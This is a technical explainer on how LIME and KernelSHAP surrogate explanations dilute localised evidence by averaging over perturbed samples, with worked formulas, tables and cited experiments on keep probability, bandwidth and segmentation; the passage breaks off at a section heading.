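# How averaging over perturbed inputs weakens localised evidence in surrogate-model explanations

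## How a surrogate explanation is computed from perturbed samples

A surrogate explanation accounts for one prediction of a complex machine-learning model by fitting a much simpler model, the surrogate, to the complex model's outputs on perturbed samples. These are copies of the input with some parts hidden or changed. The surrogate is usually linear, meaning that it adds up one number for each part of the input, called that part's attribution. If a network labels a photograph "lion" and the surrogate gives a patch of mane a large positive attribution, the user takes this as a sign that the mane pushed the network towards "lion". Because the procedure needs only the model's outputs, it works on a neural network, a random forest or a system the user can reach only over the internet.

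*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the best-known method of this kind. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) added KernelSHAP, which runs almost the same computation with different weights. LIME is still heavily used. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21,343 papers had cited the original by January 2025, and lists applications in healthcare, finance and manufacturing. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes feature attribution in general as one of the main ways people deal with complex predictive models.

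### LIME on an image

The image version works most simply. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses the standard code for it.

The program divides the image into d segments, small patches of similar colour called superpixels. By default it uses the quickshift algorithm, which groups pixels by both colour and position. Quickshift produced about 60 segments per image on the photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui tested.

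Next, the program independently keeps each segment visible with probability 0.5 and hides the rest. The result is a mask, a list z of d ones and zeros, and the program draws 1,000 masks by default. The Python package has no documented setting for the keep probability. The R version has one, which also defaults to 0.5, according to the R Project documentation.

An image classifier cannot accept an image with holes, so LIME has to fill each hidden segment. By default it uses the segment's own average colour, though the user can pick another. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that when a segment already looks much like its average colour, hiding it barely changes the image, so its attribution can be near zero even if the model depends on it.

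The program then runs the model on each altered image and records the output y, normally the probability of one class. It also gives each sample a weight π, so that images closer to the original count for more. If k of the d segments are visible, the weight is

π = exp(−D² / 2ν²), with D = 1 − √(k/d).

D is the cosine distance between the mask and a list of all ones, and ν is the bandwidth, 0.25 by default. When a fair coin decides whether each of 72 segments stays visible, about 95 per cent of masks leave between 28 and 44 visible. The formula gives a weight of 0.32 at 28 visible segments, 0.50 at 36 and 0.68 at 44. The default weights therefore favour fuller images only mildly, and the surrogate is fitted almost entirely to images with roughly half their content missing.

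Last comes the regression. LIME looks for the intercept β₀ and the coefficients β₁ to β_d that minimise

Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ βⱼ²

where i runs over the samples and j over the segments. The first term is the weighted squared error of the surrogate. The second is a ridge penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero. At the default λ = 1 it hardly matters: with 1,000 samples at an average weight near one half, the shrinkage is roughly 1/(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.25 + 1), or just under one per cent. The user usually sees the five segments with the largest positive coefficients, highlighted on the image.

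This regression is one case of a more general method. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed choosing, from a family of interpretable models, the one that minimises the sum of unfaithfulness near the input and a penalty for complexity. In their experiments, they limited complexity by capping the number of segments or words in the explanation.

Because the masks are random, two runs on the same image give somewhat different coefficients. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of samples grows. But their bound on the number of samples needed rises with the seventh power of d, so it guarantees very little at 1,000 samples.

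### Text and tables

In the text version, the segments are the distinct words of the document. According to Mardaoui and Garreau's *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020), LIME draws the number of words to delete uniformly between 1 and d, the number of distinct words, and then picks that many at random, instead of flipping a coin for each word. Some samples therefore lack a single word and others lack all of them. This is close to the sampling rule in the 2016 paper, which the image code does not follow. LIME removes every occurrence of a deleted word unless the user asks it to treat each position separately. It generates 5,000 samples by default. The documented bandwidth of 25 is equivalent to the image setting of 0.25, because the text code multiplies the cosine distance by 100.

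Tabular data needs extra steps because a column such as income has no natural "off" state. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method. LIME splits each numerical column into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. For each sample, it picks a bin at random for every column, then draws a value within that bin from a truncated normal distribution. A column counts as "kept" if the sampled value falls in the same bin as the original row's value, which happens one time in four. LIME draws each column independently, so the samples ignore any correlation between columns. Two rows that share the same bin in every column get samples from the same distribution, however far apart they are within those bins.

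The weight of a tabular sample depends on m, the number of columns in which its bin differs from the original's: π = exp(−m / 2ν²). Sources differ slightly on the default bandwidth ν, which is √(0.75d) in Garreau and von Luxburg and 0.75√d in the LIME documentation, where d is the number of columns. The documentation also lists a default of 5,000 samples.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP starts from a different idea, the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. In an explanation the players are segments or features, and v(S) is the model's output when only those in the set S are visible. The Shapley value of segment j is

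φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where S runs over all sets that leave out j. The formula is easier to read as a procedure. Start with everything hidden, reveal the segments one by one in random order, and note how much the output changes at the moment j appears. The average of that change over all orders is the Shapley value.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with all three of the following properties. The attributions plus a base value add up exactly to the model's output on the original input (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input gets an attribution of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, that feature's attribution does not fall.

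Computing the formula directly means evaluating the model on every possible mask, about 4.7 × 10²¹ of them for 72 segments. Lundberg and Lee's way round this was to find weights under which LIME's kind of regression returns Shapley values. There is no penalty term, and a mask with k visible segments gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d,k) × k × (d − k) ]

where C(d,k) is the number of masks with k segments visible. The weight is infinite when nothing or everything is visible, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on those two inputs. In practice KernelSHAP samples masks instead of listing them all.

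These weights give less influence to half-hidden images. The total weight of all masks that leave k of d segments visible is (d − 1) / [k(d − k)]. For 72 segments, that total is 1 when a single segment is visible or a single segment is hidden, but only 0.055 when 36 are visible. In LIME's image version, by contrast, nearly every sample has close to 36 visible segments.

Hidden features take their values from a background dataset that the user supplies. According to the SHAP documentation, the default number of samples is 2d + 2,048, or 2,192 for d = 72 segments. Since version 0.47, the regression keeps only ten features by default, so at least 62 of the 72 attributions are zero, regardless of how the model uses those segments.

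### Every coefficient is a difference of averages

Suppose an image has two segments, A and B. The model outputs 0.1 with both hidden, 0.3 with only A visible, 0.2 with only B visible and 0.8 with both visible. If the four masks have equal weight, the regression coefficient for a segment is the average output with that segment visible minus the average output with it hidden. For A, this is (0.3 + 0.8)/2 − (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40. For B, it is 0.30.

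The Shapley values here are also 0.40 and 0.30, but the surrogates differ. KernelSHAP's surrogate starts from the model's output with everything hidden, 0.1, so it predicts 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.8 for the original image, matching the model's output as KernelSHAP requires. The equal-weight regression has an intercept of zero and predicts 0.7 for the same image.

In the original image, hiding A lowers the model's output by 0.6. When B is already hidden, hiding A lowers it by only 0.2. The coefficient of 0.40 is halfway between these two effects, so neither method gives A's effect in the original image.

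The same reading holds for any number of segments. With fair coins, every other segment is visible about equally often whether j is visible or not, so in a large sample the separate effects of the others cancel and the difference that remains belongs to j. For a very large bandwidth, where all weights approach 1, Garreau and Mardaoui derived

βⱼ = 2 × (average output with j visible − average output overall).

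The overall average is half the average with j visible plus half the average with j hidden, so this equals the first minus the second. The formula that Garreau and von Luxburg found for tables reduces in the same way, to the average output when the sample shares the row's bin in that column minus the average when it does not. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the coefficient is roughly proportional to the average output when the word is present minus the typical average when some other word is present. At ordinary bandwidths, the averages are weighted and correction terms appear. Shapley values also fit this pattern, and Lundberg and Lee describe the formula for them as a difference of means.

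### Two forms of dilution

Suppose an image is divided into 72 segments, as in Garreau and Mardaoui's illustration of the sampling step, and a small pattern covers p of them. A detector adapted from their theory outputs 1 if all p segments are visible and 0 otherwise, and whatever fills a hidden segment destroys its part of the pattern. On the original image, hiding any one of the p segments changes the output from 1 to 0, so a user might reasonably expect each to get an attribution near 1. The coefficient is smaller when p is 2 or more, because many masks already hide at least one of the other p − 1 segments, and hiding this one then changes nothing. Those samples contribute zeros to the average, and the coefficient shrinks as p grows.

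The complaint is that a model can depend completely on a small, precise piece of evidence while its explanation is faint, spread over a wide area or hard to tell from noise. The literature has no settled name for this. "Dilution" here describes how averaging reduces the size or sharpness of such evidence. Knab and colleagues sort LIME's known problems into five categories, and dilution falls partly under locality (the samples do not represent the model's behaviour near the input) and partly under fidelity (the surrogate does not reproduce the model).

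A diluted coefficient can be an exactly correct measure of how much the output changes, on average over the perturbed samples, when a segment is visible. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as which samples to average over. On that view, the mistake is to read the coefficient as a measure of something else, such as what the segment contributes in the intact image. That seems right, but it doesn't much help a user who needed to know the segment's contribution in the intact image.

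Dilution happens in two ways. The detector is an example of one, in which the masks break up the pattern. The model applies the same rule throughout, but the evidence has several parts that count only when they appear together, and the sampling often removes some of them. How the image is divided and how much of it each mask hides both affect the result.

Local evidence can also weaken without a broken pattern, when the neighbourhood, the set of weighted samples over which LIME fits the surrogate, includes regions where the model behaves differently. For example, a lender's model might lower the approval score by 0.2 for a second credit card if the applicant is in the youngest quarter, and raise it by 0.1 for everyone else. When LIME explains the score of a young applicant with two cards, three quarters of its samples fall into other age bins. With equal weights, the coefficient for the second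 card is 0.25 × (−0.2) + 0.75 × 0.1 = +0.025, so the explanation shows the card slightly raising this applicant's score when it actually lowered it.

The proximity weights are meant to prevent this. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that binning a table before sampling leaves LIME with samples that resemble a global neighbourhood more than a local one, and that the weights counterbalance this. At the default bandwidth, which the documentation gives as 0.75√d, they do so only weakly. A sample that differs from the original in every column still gets a weight of exp(−1/1.125) = 0.41, compared with 1 for a sample that matches in all of them. For the lender's model with ten columns, the weights move the coefficient only from +0.025 to about +0.020.

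Narrowing the bandwidth makes the surrogate more local, but only up to a point. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, described both extremes for a slightly modified version of tabular LIME. With a very large bandwidth, one simple model has to approximate the function globally. With a very small one, all the samples with non-negligible weight lie in the same bins as the original row, so the surrogate has no variation to learn from and becomes a constant. Ribeiro and colleagues had already warned that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

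## How much of a pattern survives averaging over random masks

For a model that only detects a pattern, Garreau and Mardaoui calculated exactly how much of the pattern reaches the explanation produced by the image version of LIME. They started from the large-bandwidth limit given above, in which a segment's coefficient is twice the difference between the average output with that segment visible and the average output overall. This limit is linear in the model, so if the output is the sum of two parts, each coefficient is the sum of the coefficients LIME would give for the parts separately. Results for single patterns therefore also apply to models that add many patterns together.

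### A pattern that needs all its segments

The detector described above simplifies Garreau and Mardaoui's test case, a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape in a greyscale image is brighter than a threshold. The pattern is a conjunction if hiding any one of the p segments that the shape crosses stops the detection.

With fair coins, all p segments are visible with probability 1/2^p, which is also the average output overall. If segment j is already visible, only the other p − 1 still have to be, and the average rises to 1/2^(p−1). The coefficient is therefore

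βⱼ = 2 × (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1).

For a segment outside the shape, the two averages are equal and the coefficient is 0.

Each extra segment that a shape is split over halves the coefficient of every segment in the shape. The coefficient is 1/2 for a shape split over two segments and 1/128, or about 0.008, for a shape split over eight, even though hiding any one of the eight in the original image still stops the detection.

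The segments share the importance equally, as Garreau and Mardaoui describe, but the total also shrinks as the number of segments, p, grows. This total is p/2^(p−1), which equals 1 for two segments, 1/2 for four and 1/16 for eight. With eight segments, the surrogate predicts 0.035 for the original image, for which the model outputs 1. Even the best-fitting linear surrogate accounts for only p/(2^p − 1) of the variance in the model's outputs, or about 3 per cent for eight segments.

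To check the formula, Garreau and Mardaoui took a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset and set the brightness threshold at 0.5. They ran LIME five times with 1,000 samples and the default ridge penalty, filling hidden segments with black. The coefficients were close to the predicted values, approximately 1/2^(p−1) for each segment the shape touched. This confirms the algebra for one digit and a hand-made function, but it provides no evidence about how real networks combine the parts of an image.

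Here p is the number of segments whose fill breaks the pattern. With black fill and a bright shape, these are all the segments the shape touches. By default, LIME fills a segment with its average colour, which may be bright enough to keep the detector on. Hiding that segment then changes nothing, so its coefficient is about zero and the pattern effectively has one fewer part.

### Redundant patterns, and patterns that tolerate some loss

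If a detector outputs 0 or 1 and never switches off when more of the pattern appears, the limit for segment j is the share of masks in which that segment decides the output. In an eight-part conjunction, a segment decides the output only when the other seven are all visible. This happens in one out of every 2⁷ = 128 masks, so the limit is 1/128.

This share is called the Banzhaf value and was first used to measure a voter's power to swing a ballot. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that the coefficients of an unweighted regression over all masks are the Banzhaf values, and credits the result to Hammer and Holzman (1992). *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) uses the same equivalence to estimate the values from a small subset of masks. Image LIME with a large bandwidth therefore estimates Banzhaf values.

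Now suppose the eight segments are redundant, so that any one of them is enough for the model to output 1. A segment then changes the output only when the other seven are all hidden, which again happens in one mask out of 128. The formula gives the same value, since the average output is 1 with the segment visible and 1 − 1/256 overall, and twice the difference is 1/128. But hiding one segment of the intact image now has no effect, because the other seven remain visible.

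LIME therefore gives the same coefficient to a segment the prediction requires and to one that can be removed without changing the prediction. The two surrogates differ only in their intercepts, which are −0.03 for the conjunction and 0.96 for the redundant pattern. A display of the highest-scoring segments omits the intercept.

Shapley values are much larger, but they don't distinguish the two cases either. When the segments are revealed in random order, the output jumps at the last of the eight for the conjunction and at the first for the redundant pattern. Each segment is equally likely to be last or first, so each gets 1/8. In both cases, general formulas in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) reduce to the same results, 1/p for Shapley values and 1/2^(p−1) for Banzhaf values.

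Many real patterns presumably lie in between. A classifier may still recognise a face with an ear missing, but not with most of the face gone. A simple model of this is a detector that outputs 1 when at least m of eight segments are visible. Hiding or showing one segment then changes the output only when exactly m − 1 of the other seven are visible, which is true for C(7, m−1) of their 128 possible masks.

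| Segments needed, out of eight | LIME coefficient (large bandwidth) | Shapley value | Drop in output when one segment of the intact image is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (conjunction) | 1/128 = 0.008 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 7 | 7/128 = 0.055 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 6 | 21/128 = 0.164 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 5 | 35/128 = 0.273 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 35/128 = 0.273 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 21/128 = 0.164 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 2 | 7/128 = 0.055 | 0.125 | 0 |
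| 1 (redundancy) | 1/128 = 0.008 | 0.125 | 0 |

LIME's coefficient is largest for patterns that break when about half of their segments are missing, because its samples hide about half of all segments, and it is smallest at the two extremes. Hiding one segment at a time shows a strict conjunction at full strength but returns zero for every other row. This method needs only 73 model runs for 72 segments. The Shapley value is the same in every row, so it shows that a segment belongs to the pattern but not how many of the other segments the pattern needs.

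The gap between 1/8 and 1/128 arises because the two methods weight masks differently. If a fair coin flip decides whether each segment of a 72-segment image is visible, a given set of eight segments is fully visible in 0.4 per cent of masks. Drawing masks in proportion to KernelSHAP's finite weights would leave the set fully visible in about 23 per cent, because those weights are largest for masks that show almost all or almost none of the image.

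### From a faint signal to a diffuse map

LIME estimates its coefficients from a limited number of random masks, so the estimates contain noise that can hide a small coefficient. Without this noise, a small coefficient would matter little, because plotting software can rescale a map so that the largest value looks bright.

For a conjunction of p segments, the output equals 1 in a fraction 1/2^p of the samples and 0 in the rest. Its standard deviation is therefore close to √(1/2^p). Each coefficient is roughly the difference between two averages, each over about half of the n samples, so its standard error is about 2 × √(1/2^p) / √n. Dividing the true coefficient by this error gives

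signal-to-noise ratio ≈ (2/2^p) / (2/√(n × 2^p)) = √(n/2^p).

This leaves out the proximity weights and the small extra error from estimating 72 coefficients at once. With LIME's default of 1,000 samples, the ratio is about 8 for a pattern of four segments, 4 for six, 2 for eight and 1 for ten. Redundant patterns have the same ratios.

When the pattern covers eight segments, all eight are visible together in an average of 1,000/256, or about four, of 1,000 samples. The whole explanation depends on those four images. Any irrelevant segment also has a 1 in 16 chance of being visible in all four. If the image has 64 irrelevant segments, about four of them will be visible in all four images by chance, and their coefficients will be about as large as those of the pattern segments. The five highest-scoring segments will then typically include one or two that have nothing to do with the prediction.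 In about 2 per cent of runs, the complete pattern never appears in a random sample, so those samples contain no evidence of it.

The coefficients of the irrelevant segments have a limit of exactly zero, but their estimates scatter around zero with a standard error of about 0.004, and the pattern's coefficients are only 0.008. A heat map of all 72 coefficients therefore looks diffuse, with weak positive and negative patches across the image and the pattern barely standing out.

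More samples help, but the number needed doubles with each segment added to the pattern. A ratio of 5 takes 6,400 samples for a pattern of eight segments and about 100,000 for one of twelve. Garreau and Mardaoui's convergence bound does not help in choosing the number of samples, because it contains a factor of exp(4/ν²), where ν is the bandwidth. At the default bandwidth, this factor is about 6 × 10²⁷.

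Averaging weakens a pattern much less when the model still responds to it with some segments masked. If six of the eight segments are enough, the ratio at 1,000 samples is about 7, and the map should show the pattern clearly.

In a real network, the rest of the image also adds noise. Any part of the output that the linear surrogate cannot reproduce becomes random error in every coefficient. If this unexplained part has a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error at 1,000 samples is about 0.006, so a coefficient of 0.008 is hard to distinguish from noise.

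Experiments on photographs fit this account, though they don't isolate the cause. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) explained a photograph that a network had correctly labelled "hyena" with 99.5 per cent confidence. They divided it into 50, 100, 150 and then 200 segments, and averaged ten runs of 1,000 samples for each division. As the number of segments rose, the model's outputs on the samples bunched together, and the coefficients became smaller and more alike. They then repeated the comparison on 150 ImageNet photographs. For some, nearly all the outputs were close to zero at 200 segments, and the maps picked out no region. Other photographs did not have this problem.

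LIME hid about half of the hyena image throughout, but the size of the segments changed. Smaller segments cut the same animal into more parts, which means a larger p in the formula. This may be one reason for the effect, and another may be that a photograph full of small holes looks less like anything the network saw in training.

LIME's explanations also vary a good deal between random seeds. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME with ten seeds on 100 ImageNet photographs and compared the 20 highest-scoring segments from each run. At the default bandwidth, even with more than 2,000 samples, the overlap between two runs was about 0.4 on the Jaccard index (shared items divided by distinct items), which means they agreed on about 11 segments out of 20. Tan and colleagues attribute this to very small sample weights combined with the ridge penalty, so dilution is not the only possible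 explanation.

### Why the proximity weights do not restore the pattern

LIME's proximity weights ought to favour samples where the pattern is whole, but at the default settings they make little difference.

The weights depend only on how many segments a mask hides, so two masks that each hide 30 of 72 segments get the same weight even if one leaves the pattern intact and the other destroys it. The range of the weights is also narrow. A half-hidden image has a weight of about 0.50 and the original a weight of 1, so a nearly complete image counts at most about twice as much as a typical sample.

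That factor of two would matter only if many of the samples were nearly complete images, and almost none are. If a fair coin toss decides whether each of 72 segments is visible, at least three quarters of them are visible in about one draw in 80,000, and no more than one is hidden in less than one draw in 10¹⁹. Rashid and colleagues describe the samples as forming a kind of sphere around the original image, with almost none close to it.

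With 72 segments, the weights raise the average share of visible segments from 50 to about 51 per cent. For an eight-segment conjunction, this raises the limit of each coefficient from 0.0078 to about 0.0090, still far below the Shapley value of 0.125.

Published versions of the weight formula differ by a constant in the exponent. A half-hidden image gets a weight of about 0.25 in Rashid and colleagues' version and about 0.71 in the version used in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023). Even the steepest version would raise the coefficient only to about 0.010.

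Lin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They computed the exact rule by which LIME turns model outputs into attributions, for inputs with 10, 15, 20 and 25 features, and compared it with the Banzhaf rule. At the default bandwidths, as they define them, the difference was close to zero. As they narrowed the bandwidth towards zero, LIME's rule approached that of hiding one segment at a time. They showed this limit numerically but did not prove it. A narrow enough bandwidth would therefore make the weights do what users hope for, but the defaults are near the opposite end. The limit also assumes access to every possible mask. In practice, LIME samples masks, and a very narrow bandwidth gives almost all of the samples negligible weight in the regression.

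Narrowing the bandwidth also makes the ridge penalty matter. At the default settings the penalty is negligible and shrinks all the coefficients in nearly the same proportion, so it contributes almost nothing to the fall from 1 to 1/128. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for tabular data, the penalty matters only if it is comparable in size to the number of samples or if the weights are close to zero. A narrow bandwidth brings the weights close to zero. For an image with 72 segments and 1,000 samples, a bandwidth of 0.1 lowers the average weight to about 0.02, and the same penalty then shrinks the coefficients by about 15 per cent. At 0.05, the average weight of the random samples is about 0.00001, and the penalty far outweighs them.

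Tan and colleagues describe this regime as normal for LIME. Their formula measures distance by counting the hidden segments, whereas Garreau and Mardaoui's uses the cosine distance. With 20 segments, the counting formula gives a half-hidden image a weight of around 10⁻⁷⁰, so the penalty completely dominates the fit. The cosine formula gives the same image a weight of 0.50, and the penalty does not dominate. It is therefore unclear how much of the instability Tan and colleagues measured would occur in the standard image code.

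### Conjunctions of words

Averaging weakens localised evidence less in text explanations. LIME draws the number of words to delete uniformly at random, instead of deleting each word with probability 1/2, so many samples keep nearly all their words.

Mardaoui and Garreau calculated that for a large bandwidth, p given words out of d distinct ones all survive with probability (d − p) / ((p + 1)d), which is close to 1/(p + 1) in a long document. For a model that outputs 1 only if all p words are present, their results put the coefficient of each of these words at approximately

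6 / ((p + 1)(p + 2)).

The coefficients of all other words are small, of order 1/d. The formula gives 1 for a single word and 0.5 for a pair, the same as for images. For eight words it gives 0.067, more than eight times the image value of 0.008. The coefficient falls roughly as 1/p², where p is the number of words, instead of halving with each added word.

The noise is also lower. In a document of 35 distinct words, about 430 of the default 5,000 samples contain all eight words of such a pattern, compared with about 20 if a fair coin flip decided whether to keep each word.

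Lin and colleagues found that LIME nearly coincides with the Banzhaf value, but their finding does not apply to this case, even though they list the default text bandwidth. Their calculation assumes that every mask is equally likely before weighting, which is true of LIME's image code but not its text code.

Mardaoui and Garreau tested their theory on a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". They ran LIME 100 times at its default settings on a Yelp review with 35 distinct words, and the coefficients agreed with the theory's predictions. "Food", at the root of the tree, scored higher than the other two words. For a long document and a large bandwidth, their formula gives about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others. If all three words are present, deleting any one of them leaves the output at 1, so a method that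 deletes one word at a time would find no effect. Averaging is useful here because it reveals evidence that other words in the document can replace.

### What averaging leaves intact

Averaging does not weaken a pattern that lies within a single segment. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that the segment containing the pattern gets a coefficient of exactly 1 and every other segment gets 0, at any bandwidth. Averaging also leaves evidence that simply adds up at full strength. For a linear model, a segment's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of the model's weight times the difference between the pixel and its fill. This sum equals the change in output from hiding only that segment, and it does not depend on the bandwidth. Five runs on an MNIST digit matched this prediction.

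For a single conjunction, LIME also ranks the segments correctly given enough samples, because the conjunction's segments have positive limits and all the others have limits of zero. Garreau and Mardaoui conclude that LIME gives meaningful explanations of shape detectors, which is correct insofar as LIME identifies the segments the detector uses.

The ranking is less dependable when a model combines different kinds of evidence. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to its output when a background patch is visible and 0.98 when all eight segments of an object are visible. By linearity, the background patch gets a coefficient of 0.02 and each object segment gets 0.98/128, or about 0.008. The background patch therefore ranks first, even though hiding it in the intact image lowers the output by only 0.02, while hiding any object segment lowers it by 0.98. More samples will not correct the order, because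 it is wrong even in the limit of infinitely many samples.

Averaging also makes attributions more stable when the model's outputs change. Lin and colleagues measured how far the attributions can move for a given total change in the outputs over all masks. Among methods that treat all segments alike and keep each attribution within the range of that segment's actual effects, the Banzhaf value is the most stable and hiding one segment at a time is the least. For 72 segments, their formulas give a maximum movement of about 8.5 for hiding one segment at a time, 0.17 for Shapley values and 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for Banzhaf values. This stability has the same cause as dilution. When no single output has much influence on the result, a pattern that appears in very few outputs has little influence either. The advantage disappears if every output can shift by up to some fixed amount, because the bound is then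 the same for all three methods.

How much of this applies to a real classifier depends on how nearly its score is a sum of separate contributions from the segments, and the evidence on that is only indirect. Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with a linear approximation of each model. They built the approximation from integrated gradients, which average the model's sensitivity to each pixel along a path between the original image and its filled-in version. LIME and the approximation would agree completely for a linear model. On small CIFAR-10 images, the Jaccard overlap between the five segments that each method scored highest was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a network with twelve layers. On larger photographs it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, against about 0.05 for a random choice. The decline suggests that larger networks rely more on combinations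 of segments, although noise in LIME's estimates would also lower the overlap.

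## Choosing the segments and how many to hide at once

Users can change how many segments a pattern spans, how many each sample hides, which segments are hidden together, and what replaces them. Many of these changes need no extra model queries, but a setting that brings out one kind of evidence often weakens another.

### The keep probability

The image calculations so far assumed a fair coin. Suppose instead that each segment independently stays visible with probability q. For a large bandwidth, the coefficient of segment j is still the average output with j visible minus the average output with j hidden. In a conjunction of p segments, the output is 0 whenever j is hidden. When j is visible, the output is 1 only if the other p − 1 segments are visible too, so

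βⱼ = q^(p−1) − 0 = q^(p−1).

If the p segments are redundant, the output is 1 whenever j is visible. When j is hidden, the output is still 1 unless all the others are hidden as well, so

βⱼ = 1 − [1 − (1−q)^(p−1)] = (1−q)^(p−1).

The two formulas agree only at q = 0.5. Raising q to 0.9 increases the coefficient of an eight-segment conjunction from 0.008 to 0.48. The same change reduces the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.1 for two redundant segments, and from 0.008 to 0.0000001 for eight.

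Patterns that tolerate some loss fall in between. If the model needs any m of eight segments, the coefficient is C(7, m−1) × q^(m−1) × (1−q)^(8−m), which is largest at q = (m−1)/7.

| Segments needed, out of eight | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | Average over all q from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (conjunction) | below 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.478 | 0.125 |
| 7 | below 0.001 | 0.055 | 0.372 | 0.125 |
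| 6 | below 0.001 | 0.164 | 0.124 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.273 | 0.003 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.372 | 0.055 | below 0.001 | 0.125 |
| 1 (redundancy) | 0.478 | 0.008 | below 0.001 | 0.125 |

No single keep probability reveals the evidence in every row. The last column shows the Shapley value, which Rashid and colleagues write as an average over all keep probabilities, following a 1972 result by Guillermo Owen.

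Running LIME separately at several rates shows the differences between the rows that the average hides. Three runs of 1,000 samples, at q = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, require 3,000 model queries. If a segment's coefficient rises steadily with q, the model probably needs that segment together with others. If the coefficient falls, other segments can probably substitute for that one. If the segments' effects add up, the coefficient is the same at every rate. The run at q = 0.1 needs the most caution, because nine tenths of each image is fill and the network may be reacting to the fill.

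A high keep probability also makes a conjunction easier to distinguish from noise. At q = 0.9 and 1,000 samples, the coefficients of irrelevant segments scatter around zero with a standard error of about 0.03. The coefficients of the segments in the eight-segment pattern are about 16 standard errors above zero, compared with two at q = 0.5.

Raising q further makes the estimates less precise, because the regression estimates a segment's effect by comparing samples that show it with samples that hide it, and fewer samples hide it as q rises. The standard error due to background variation unrelated to the pattern is proportional to 1/√(n × q × (1−q)). It is about two thirds larger at q = 0.9 than at 0.5, and about five times as large at 0.99 as at 0.5. With 72 segments and q = 0.99, nearly half of the samples would be the unaltered image.

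If the user knew p, q = 1 − 1/p would be a reasonable choice for a conjunction. It hides one of the pattern's segments per sample on average and gives a coefficient between 0.37 and 0.5, however large p is. Users rarely know p in advance, which is another reason to try several rates.

### The size of the segments

Larger segments reduce p. If a pattern spans two of 18 segments, cutting every segment into four gives 72 segments, and the pattern may span eight of them. At q = 0.5, its coefficients then fall from 1/2 to 1/128, and the regression has four times as many coefficients to estimate from the same number of queries.

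Large segments produce a coarse map. With 18 equal segments, each covers nearly 6 per cent of the image, and LIME highlights the whole segment even if the model uses only a few of its pixels. A large segment can also contain evidence both for and against the prediction, which may cancel out.

Ideally, each segment would follow the outline of something the model responds to. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) introduced DSEG-LIME in *Beyond Pixels* on the assumption that these things are mostly recognisable objects and their parts. The method replaces LIME's usual segmentation with the output of Segment Anything (SAM), a large model trained to outline objects in images.

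SAM proposes many overlapping regions, such as a car and its doors. DSEG-LIME discards regions smaller than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, placing one region under another that mostly contains it. The top level of the tree supplies the first set of segments, and any uncovered pixels join the nearest segment. DSEG-LIME then runs LIME as usual. If the user wants more detail, it splits the highest-scoring segments into their parts and runs LIME again.

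Knab and colleagues tested this on 100 images, mostly from ImageNet, using the EfficientNetB4 classifier and 256 queries per run. They tuned four older segmentation algorithms to produce about 21 segments per image, so the comparison is mainly about where the boundaries fall. Each explanation highlighted up to three segments. The table gives the results for standard LIME. Incremental deletion measures how much of the classifier's confidence remains as the program removes segments in order of importance, so lower is better.

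| Segmentation | Prediction changes when the highlighted segments are removed (of 100) | Prediction survives on the highlighted segments alone (of 100) | Incremental deletion | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEG, one level | 72 | 77 | 1.12 | 256 |
| DSEG, two levels | 45 | 63 | 1.29 | 512 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.81 | 256 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.79 | 256 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 1.49 | 256 |
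| Quickshift (LIME's default) | 33 | 68 | 1.57 | 256 |

The large gain in the first column fits the idea that keeping an object in one segment prevents its evidence from being diluted. Part of the gain may come from area, since DSEG's explanations covered 17 per cent of the image, against 15 per cent for SLIC and 12 per cent for the other three methods. In the remaining columns, Watershed did slightly better than DSEG when only the highlighted segments remained, and both SLIC and Watershed did better on incremental deletion. With three modified versions of LIME, however, DSEG's incremental deletion score improved to between 0.44 and 0.50, well ahead of the other methods.

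In a study with 87 participants and 20 images, people preferred DSEG's explanations, rating them 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the next best method. But people may like a neat outline of a whole object even if the classifier uses only part of it, so these ratings are weak evidence about what the classifier uses.

The method also depends on SAM finding the right boundaries. In a photograph of a hermit crab against sand, SAM treated the whole image as one segment, so LIME had no separate segments to compare. SLIC still divided the image, and LIME produced an explanation from those segments.

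### Refining from coarse to fine

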